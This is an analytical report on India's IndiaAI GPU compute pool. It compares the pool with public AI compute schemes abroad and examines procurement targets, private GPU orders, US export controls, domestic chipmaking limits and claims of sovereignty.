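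Britain's AI Research Resource relies mainly on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 GH200s. Dawn, an older machine in Cambridge, adds the equivalent of fewer than 1,000 H100s.

The European Union's "AI factories" are centres that offer technical help and computing time on public supercomputers. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has 23,536 GH200s. JUPITER, MareNostrum 5 in Spain, Leonardo in Italy and Arrhenius in Sweden together provide about 35,000 H100-equivalents. Finland's LUMI, which uses AMD chips, would add a few thousand. Scientists also use these machines for work such as climate modelling, so only part of their computing time goes to AI.

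South Korea's scheme is the most similar to India's because private cloud companies run the chips, but the Korean state buys them. The State of AI Report counts 6,120 government-procured B200s at NHN Cloud and 2,040 at Kakao. The total of 8,160 almost equals the number of B200s Yotta has listed in India, but the Korean chips are installed. The Korean government plans to expand to as many as 50,000 GPUs.

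| Scheme | H100-equivalents | Who owns the chips | Price to users | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: IndiaAI pool | 44,000 listed | Private providers | Usually 60% of the tender price; free for foundation model teams | Start-ups, small firms, researchers, students, government bodies |
| United States: NAIRR | No fixed total | Public centres and companies | Free | US-based researchers and teachers; some small firms with federal grants |
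| United Kingdom: AI Research Resource | About 6,300 | Public bodies | Free | Researchers, start-ups and small firms, through calls for proposals |
| European Union: AI factories | About 35,000, shared with other science | The EU and member states' institutions | Free for start-ups and small firms | European firms and researchers, through calls of different sizes |
| South Korea: government GPUs | At least 18,600 | The state | Free for universities; a small share of the market price for firms | Universities, research institutes and companies, by competition |

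India's total is the largest in the table, but it counts chips that providers have offered, while the British, European and Korean totals consist almost entirely of installed ones. Without Yotta's B200s, India would be well behind the European Union. India also has far more people to serve, so its pool has only about 30 H100-equivalents per million people, compared with roughly 80 in the European Union, 90 in Britain and 360 in South Korea.

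An ordinary user of the pool pays more than most users of these public schemes, who pay little or nothing. A British researcher can run a project on Isambard-AI for free, while an Indian researcher with the usual subsidy would pay ₹92 an hour for a similar chip. The Indian government advertises its GPU time as among the cheapest in the world, which may be true in comparison with commercial clouds.

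When a state owns a supercomputer and offers free access to it, taxpayers pay for the idle hours as well as the busy ones. India leaves the risk of idle hours to the providers, but has little say over how they connect the chips. Isambard-AI has more GPUs on one network than Sarvam received, even though Britain's scheme is a seventh the size of India's pool.

The schemes also differ in the size of their grants. The EU has a fast route for requests of up to 50,000 GPU-hours, ten times the limit for automatic approval in India. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, launched in April 2026, offers a start-up around a million GPU-hours and an investment of up to £20 million, according to AI Tech Connect. The website describes India as spreading cheap access widely and Britain as concentrating on a few companies.

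That is a fair description of the portal's ordinary projects, whose average grant of 39,300 GPU-hours is a twenty-fifth of the British package. It does not fit the foundation model teams. Sarvam alone received nearly 18 million GPU-hours, about as much as 18 British start-ups would get, or more than a third of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

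## Where would more GPUs come from, and who would control them?

Private companies would buy most of India's next GPUs, which American firms design and Taiwan's TSMC makes. In February 2026 the government promised to add 20,000 GPUs to the pool within weeks, but the official list has grown by fewer than 7,000 since then. The government plans to secure another 10,000 by buying five years of GPU time in advance. Private purchases could be far larger, but Indian start-ups may get little access to those GPUs. For example, AM Intelligence, a Hyderabad company with a binding order for 9,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, has already sold its first capacity to an American customer.

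### Targets and deliveries

Vaishnaw announced the 20,000 GPUs on 17 February, the second day of the India AI Impact Summit. According to NeGD's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000*, they would arrive "in the coming weeks", which would have brought the pool to about 58,000. Telecom Live's *India to more than double its GPU capacity in six months* adds that the government would order another 40,000 separately, and that more than 50,000 new GPUs would be running within six months. On 27 February, Vaishnaw raised the target to at least 200,000 without giving a detailed timeline, Angel One reported.

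Outlook Respawn reported in July that the target was 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. That figure may come from the summit plan, since 38,000, 20,000 and 40,000 add up to 98,000. The Mission's chief executive had said in *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity beyond 100,000* that he expected the next phase of Indian AI research to require more than 100,000 GPUs.

| Target | Due | Latest official list |
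|---|---|---|
| 20,000 more GPUs | Spring 2026 | 6,850 more |
| Over 50,000 more GPUs | August 2026 | 6,850 more |
| 100,000 in total | End of 2026 | 45,081 (45%) |
| At least 200,000 in total | No date | 45,081 (23%) |

The pool has grown only slightly beyond 38,231 GPUs. Press Information Bureau's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026), dated 13 August, puts it at more than 45,000 in June, which agrees with the table on IndiaAI's portal. Almost all the growth came from two existing providers that offered more GPUs. In July Vaishnaw again assured industry leaders that computing capacity would grow, but the ministry's statement in Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) contains no number or date.

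Some reports give a higher total of 62,000 GPUs. The undated *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation* attributes the increase to 24,000 GPUs that the ministry had "reportedly" added to the earlier 38,000. Outlook Respawn says the 62,000 covers the "broader" Mission ecosystem and still gives 38,000 for the portal.

The extra 24,000 in the 62,000 figure may be GPUs that firms had offered in the fourth tender round but the Mission had not yet accepted. Yotta alone proposed 17,000 of Nvidia's B300s in that round, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. The Press Information Bureau's lower figure in August is strong evidence that the extra GPUs were not in the pool by then.

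It is also unclear which GPUs would count towards the 200,000. *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs* describes the target as a public-private partnership. If the government counts chips that companies buy for their own customers, it could come close to the target without offering Indian start-ups many more subsidised GPU hours.

### Buying five years of GPU time

Bidders in the fourth round warned that rising costs and short contracts made large investments hard to sustain. The terms officials described to Business Standard in October 2026 address both complaints. The government would buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs from the winning bidders and give it to start-ups, researchers and others as they apply.

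One of the officials gave the example of AMD's MI300X, which has an L1 price of ₹168 an hour. One such chip can supply 43,800 GPU-hours over five years, worth ₹73.6 lakh ($79,000). The next table compares the existing and new terms for this chip, in ₹ lakh. It assumes that users would still pay 60 per cent of the price, which the officials did not confirm.

| Share of hours used | Provider earns, existing terms | State pays, existing terms | Provider earns, new terms | State pays, new terms |
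|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 16.2 | 6.5 | 73.6 | 63.9 |
| 60% | 44.2 | 17.7 | 73.6 | 47.1 |
| 100% | 73.6 | 29.4 | 73.6 | 29.4 |

The new terms cost the state nothing extra if users fill every hour. In early 2026, 22 per cent of the pool was in use, and at that level the state would pay almost ten times as much as it does now. The provider's income would no longer depend on how many people apply.

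The state would also take on the risk that the chips become outdated. AMD launched the MI300X in December 2023, so a contract starting in 2027 would end when the design was more than eight years old. If rents fell, the government would still owe the agreed price unless the contract allowed reductions.

Providers would still have to pay for the chips, install them on time and keep them running, and a weaker rupee would still raise the cost of imported parts. But a company with five years of guaranteed income can borrow more easily. The official said the purchase would help providers get the right valuation for their GPUs and attract investors.

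The existing terms allow the government to list GPUs that providers have not yet bought. In return for the extra risk of buying five years of GPU time, it could insist on installed chips, a minimum level of service and a single fast network, which would help teams that train large models. The officials did not mention such conditions or say whether the government would pay upfront or monthly. Paying upfront would expose it to a large loss if a provider failed.

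The Mission's budget would limit how far the government could extend these terms. At the average L1 price of about ₹115, 10,000 GPUs would cost ₹1,007 crore a year before any payments from users, slightly more than the Mission's whole budget for 2026-27. The contracts would also run beyond the Mission's five-year term, which began in March 2024. Paying for the 155,000 GPUs still needed to reach the 200,000 target would cost about ₹78,000 crore over five years, seven and a half times the Mission's outlay.

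### Selling GPU time abroad

Business Standard reports that the government is "likely to encourage" providers to sell time on the GPUs they have added to the pool to anyone in the world at commercial rates. These sales would reduce the providers' risk at no cost to the state.

In exchange, the state would lose some control over the pool. A foreign company that rents 2,000 GPUs for two years will want to keep them for the full term, even if an Indian team wins a grant in the meantime. The officials did not describe a right to call GPUs back or a share that providers must keep free for approved users. Without such a rule, a GPU could remain on the official list while a customer abroad uses it full time. With both changes, the government would firmly control the hours it has bought but have a weaker claim on the rest of the pool.

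### The government's own system at Shastri Park

The government has also ordered its own machine, a "High-Performance AI Compute System" of around 1.1 exaFLOPS. Prasada told the Lok Sabha about the purchase order in August 2026, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. The machine will go into a data centre in Shastri Park, Delhi, that belongs to the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT service.

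One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. But the speed of a chip depends on the precision of the numbers, meaning how many bits the computer uses for each, and the press account of the reply does not give the precision. The choice makes an enormous difference:

| Precision | H100s needed for 1.1 exaFLOPS | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 16,400 | Climate models and other scientific simulations |
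| 16-bit | 1,110 | Training AI models |
| 8-bit | 560 | Running AI models, and some training |

The system's quoted speed is much more likely to be for 16-bit or 8-bit precision than for 64-bit. Its name suggests that the figure is for AI work, and at 64-bit precision it would be one of the fastest supercomputers in the world, which the government would surely have advertised. At 16-bit or 8-bit, the system would have the computing power of roughly 560 to 1,110 H100s, between 1 and 3 per cent of the pool. It could be smaller still, because chipmakers sometimes quote 4-bit speeds or figures that assume the chip can skip half the calculations.

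Even a small system could be useful for work that ministries don't want to put on a private company's servers. The government would decide who uses it and wouldn't have to compete with commercial customers, but it would pay for idle hours and for replacing the machine.

### Private orders are much larger

Yotta, which supplies nearly half of the original pool, plans the largest purchase. Its chief executive, Sunil Gupta, said in August that the company was "in the process of ordering" 50,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). The Rubin GPUs and their networking would cost about $7.5 billion, nearly seven times the Mission's five-year outlay. Building the data centre would cost another $750 million.

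| Company | GPUs | Status | Expected delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM Intelligence | 9,000 Vera Rubin | Binding order, August 2026 | First quarter of 2027 |
| Yotta | 50,000 Vera Rubin and 45,000 GB300 | Preparing to order | March to June 2027 |
| Yotta | 17,000 B300 | Offered to the Mission in the fourth round | Not given |

Adding up these numbers could count some chips more than once, because Yotta's bid to the Mission, its planned order and Nvidia's description of its cloud may include some of the same ones. Nvidia describes the cloud as running on more than 20,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. That generation includes both the B300 and the GB300, which combines B300 GPUs with an Nvidia processor.

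If Yotta completes the purchase, the Rubin GPUs and the GB300s would together have the computing power of about 550,000 H100s, more than 12 times that of the pool and half that of Colossus 2. A Rubin GPU can perform about 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, nearly nine times as many as an H100.

The plan looks very ambitious for Yotta's intended site. Gupta said the GPUs would go into a 120-megawatt data centre in Delhi, due to open between May and August 2027. A rack of Rubin GPUs is likely to need at least 2.6 kilowatts per GPU, and a GB300 rack needs about 1.9. All 95,000 GPUs would draw more than 200 megawatts before cooling, and the Rubin GPUs alone would draw about 130. Yotta would have to put many of the chips elsewhere, run them below full power or expand the site. There is also reason for caution because nobody has confirmed that Yotta has installed its B200s.

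AM Intelligence, part of the group that owns the renewable energy producer Greenko, placed a smaller but binding order for 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin "systems", according to Business Standard's *Data centre firm AM Intelligence orders 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin systems* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Free Press Journal's *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin System* gives the delivery date as the first quarter of 2027.

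The 9,000 "systems" that AM Intelligence ordered are probably single GPUs. Business Standard's *AMI orders 9,000 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs, plans $8 bn capex* (2026) describes them as GPUs. At Yotta's price of about $150,000 per Rubin GPU, they would cost $1.35 billion, which fits within the roughly $8 billion AM Intelligence plans to spend. If each system were a rack of 72 GPUs, the order would come to 648,000 GPUs and cost $97 billion.

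The reports differ on what the $8 billion would buy. Bloomberg links it to a planned one gigawatt of computing capacity, while Business Standard's other story links it to an initial 200 megawatts. The smaller figure is more credible, since Yotta expects to pay more than $8 billion for a 120-megawatt site. The 9,000 GPUs would use only about an eighth of AM Intelligence's 200 megawatts, so the GPUs for most of its planned capacity are not yet on order.

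Even so, this one order would have the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, nearly twice that of the pool. Mahesh Kolli, Greenko's president, told Bloomberg that a US customer had bought the initial capacity and that customers were "hunting desperately" for more. The company also lists teams building Indian models among its customers. Demand from large foreign buyers can exist alongside weak uptake of the Mission's GPUs by Indian start-ups.

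To support this export business, India has offered a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign companies that set up data centres there, according to SuperKalam, an exam-preparation website. Vajiram & Ravi (2026), which trains candidates for India's civil service exams, sees the tax holiday and the Mission's smaller budget as part of a shift from subsidies to private investment. The parliamentary committee's explanation that the budget was cut because of slow spending is better documented. But under both policies, India ends up with many more GPUs, and the Mission controls a shrinking share of them.

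### Which countries does the supply depend on?

NeGD reported that the March 2026 reply described GPUs as "primarily manufactured in one country". This understates India's dependence, because the United States could also cut off the supply. TSMC makes most of the pool's chips in Taiwan, but American companies designed every type, and the US government decides where those companies may sell them.

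The US rules for India have changed twice since the start of 2025. In 2022 and 2023 the US Department of Commerce began to require licences for exporting powerful AI chips to China and a number of other countries, but not to India. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which extended the controls to most of the world. Companies in 18 close partner countries could still buy freely. India fell into a middle group with these limits:

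- The whole country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027.
- Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and did not count towards the limit.
- A company that met US security requirements could apply for a separate allowance, which would reach the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

The pool, at about 44,000 H100-equivalents, would have only just fitted under the national limit, although some of its chips were already in India. Yotta's planned purchase would have been too large even for the separate allowance.

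On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. SuperKalam writes that the previous US administration had restricted the number of GPUs India could import, but that limit never took effect. The older controls continued to apply, and under them an Indian company can generally import Nvidia's best chips without a licence unless its parent company is based in China or another restricted country. No new limit for India appears to have replaced the diffusion rule.

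In February 2026, the two governments reached an interim trade agreement to significantly expand trade in GPUs and other data centre equipment, according to Vajiram & Ravi. India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on chip supply chains, during the summit that month. Telangana Today (2026) cites industry estimates that lower import duties could cut the cost of a GPU data centre by around 14 per cent. That would save Yotta's Delhi project about $1.2 billion, roughly the Mission's whole outlay.

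None of this guarantees India a supply. The US withdrew the diffusion rule four months after publishing it, and Indian buyers had no say in either decision. A later US government could set a new limit just as quickly.

The US rules also affect the providers' own sales abroad. In May 2025 the Department of Commerce warned that a cloud company may need a licence if it knows that a customer from China will use advanced chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons. An Indian provider that offers H100s to anyone in the world would therefore have to check who its customers are and what they are doing.

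Nvidia's backlog of orders may currently limit India's access to GPUs more than the law does. Bloomberg reports backlogs of several years for Nvidia's large systems. Amazon announced in August that it would deploy another 2 million high-end Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, about 20 times as many as Yotta wants. With this much demand, Nvidia can choose whose orders to fill first, and Indian providers are small customers.

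### Why can't Indian chips replace them yet?

The March reply presented India's chip plants and processor projects as steps towards self-reliance. The largest plant, which Tata Electronics is building in Gujarat for ₹91,526 crore ($9.8 billion), will process 50,000 silicon wafers a month with technologies from 110 to 28 nanometres, according to IANS. These numbers name generations of manufacturing, and a smaller number means more transistors fit into the same area. Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process, and its H100 uses a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

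Nvidia last used 28 nanometres for its best GPUs in about 2015. The largest had 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres of silicon. An H100 has 80 billion, so building it at the same density would take:

80 billion ÷ 8 billion × 601 mm² = about 6,000 mm².

Standard chipmaking machines cannot print a chip larger than about 858 square millimetres, so Tata would have to split the design into at least seven large chips. Together, these would use far more electricity than one H100 and lose time exchanging data. A GPU also needs very fast memory and advanced packaging to join the memory to the processor. Three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the production of this memory.

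A 28-nanometre plant could still make some useful AI chips. Google's first TPU, which it began using in its data centres in 2015, was made with this process and could perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about two-fifths as many as an L4. It could run finished models but not train them. Similar chips could work in cameras, cars or factory equipment, but would not help a team train a large language model.

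India's processor projects use RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor understands). Designers don't have to pay a foreign company to use it, and no foreign company can withdraw it. But to build a GPU with it, engineers still have to design thousands of cores that do arithmetic in parallel, find a plant to make the chip, and write software that AI developers will accept in place of Nvidia's.

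Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* reports that the government also plans to commercialise SHAKTI and VEGA, two families of Indian RISC-V processors. These general-purpose processors can manage a server but can't replace its GPUs. The March reply mentions GPU and accelerator projects under the National Supercomputing Mission, but no finished chip.

An Indian chip design would not end the dependence on Taiwan either. By March 2026, foreign plants had successfully made seven of 16 chips designed under a government support scheme, including some at 12 nanometres at TSMC, according to TelecomTalk. The scheme pays at most ₹15 crore ($1.6 million) towards each design, while estimates of the cost of designing a leading AI chip usually run to hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of its projects are for products such as electricity meters and surveillance cameras.

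In July 2026 the government approved ₹1,27,500 crore ($13.7 billion) for the second phase of its chip programme, 12 times the outlay of the IndiaAI Mission. But the chip programme has also had trouble spending its money. It used 23 per cent of its funds in 2023-24, 9 per cent in 2024-25 and an estimated 61 per cent in 2025-26, according to PRS Legislative Research, which analyses India's budget for members of parliament.

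Assembling servers in India would keep little of their value in the country. A MeitY official said in *Centre to revise PLI 2.0 incentives in view of high GPU prices* that GPUs now make up almost 90 per cent of a server's cost, up from 70 per cent. India makes no high-performance GPUs, so even if local factories made everything else, about nine-tenths of the money would go abroad.

### Is the pool sovereign?

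The government uses the word "sovereign" freely. The Press Information Bureau, for example, describes the 45,000 GPUs under the heading "Sovereign AI Computing Capacity At Scale". NVIDIA also uses the word for the data centres that Yotta and the engineering company Larsen & Toubro are building with its chips. As an American company selling to other countries, NVIDIA has an interest in persuading governments that buying from it makes them independent.

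The best argument for calling the pool sovereign is that the chips are on Indian soil, which gives users protections that a start-up renting GPUs in Virginia lacks. Indian courts and regulators have authority over the data centres, and Indian companies run most of them. A hospital or ministry can train a model without sending its data abroad. If the United States stopped exports, the installed GPUs would keep working, although repairs and software updates would become harder.

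Critics can point out that India controls neither the chip designs nor the factories, and that the pool can't grow if another country refuses to sell. In a 2025 article on India's "GPU chokepoints", ThePrint quoted Gupta as saying that building AI models at a global level requires access to semiconductors and sustained investment in high-end GPUs.

Foreign companies also have a role in the pool. Google Cloud is the service provider for a fifth of the listed chips, and US law can require American companies to hand over data they control even when it is stored abroad. Japan's NTT owns Netmagic, another provider.

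The answer depends on which part of the system is in question:

| Part of the system | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Who gets a subsidy | IndiaAI |
| The data centres | Mostly Indian companies, under Indian law |
| What providers buy, and when | The providers |
| Chip design and core software | American companies |
| Chip manufacturing | Mainly TSMC in Taiwan |
| Permission to export | The US government |

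The installed chips can fairly be called "sovereign" because they are in India and subject to Indian law. The word is misleading for the pool's future growth, which depends on foreign suppliers and on what private companies decide to buy. Few countries could add GPUs without relying on foreign suppliers, since even the United States depends on factories in Taiwan. But the US government can restrict exports to India, and India has no comparable power over American chip companies.

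The government could increase its control without making its own chips. It could reserve capacity for Indian users in the providers' contracts, require notice before a provider rents a large block of GPUs abroad, and keep spare parts in the country. The government will fully control who uses the Shastri Park system, but the chips in it will almost certainly be foreign too.
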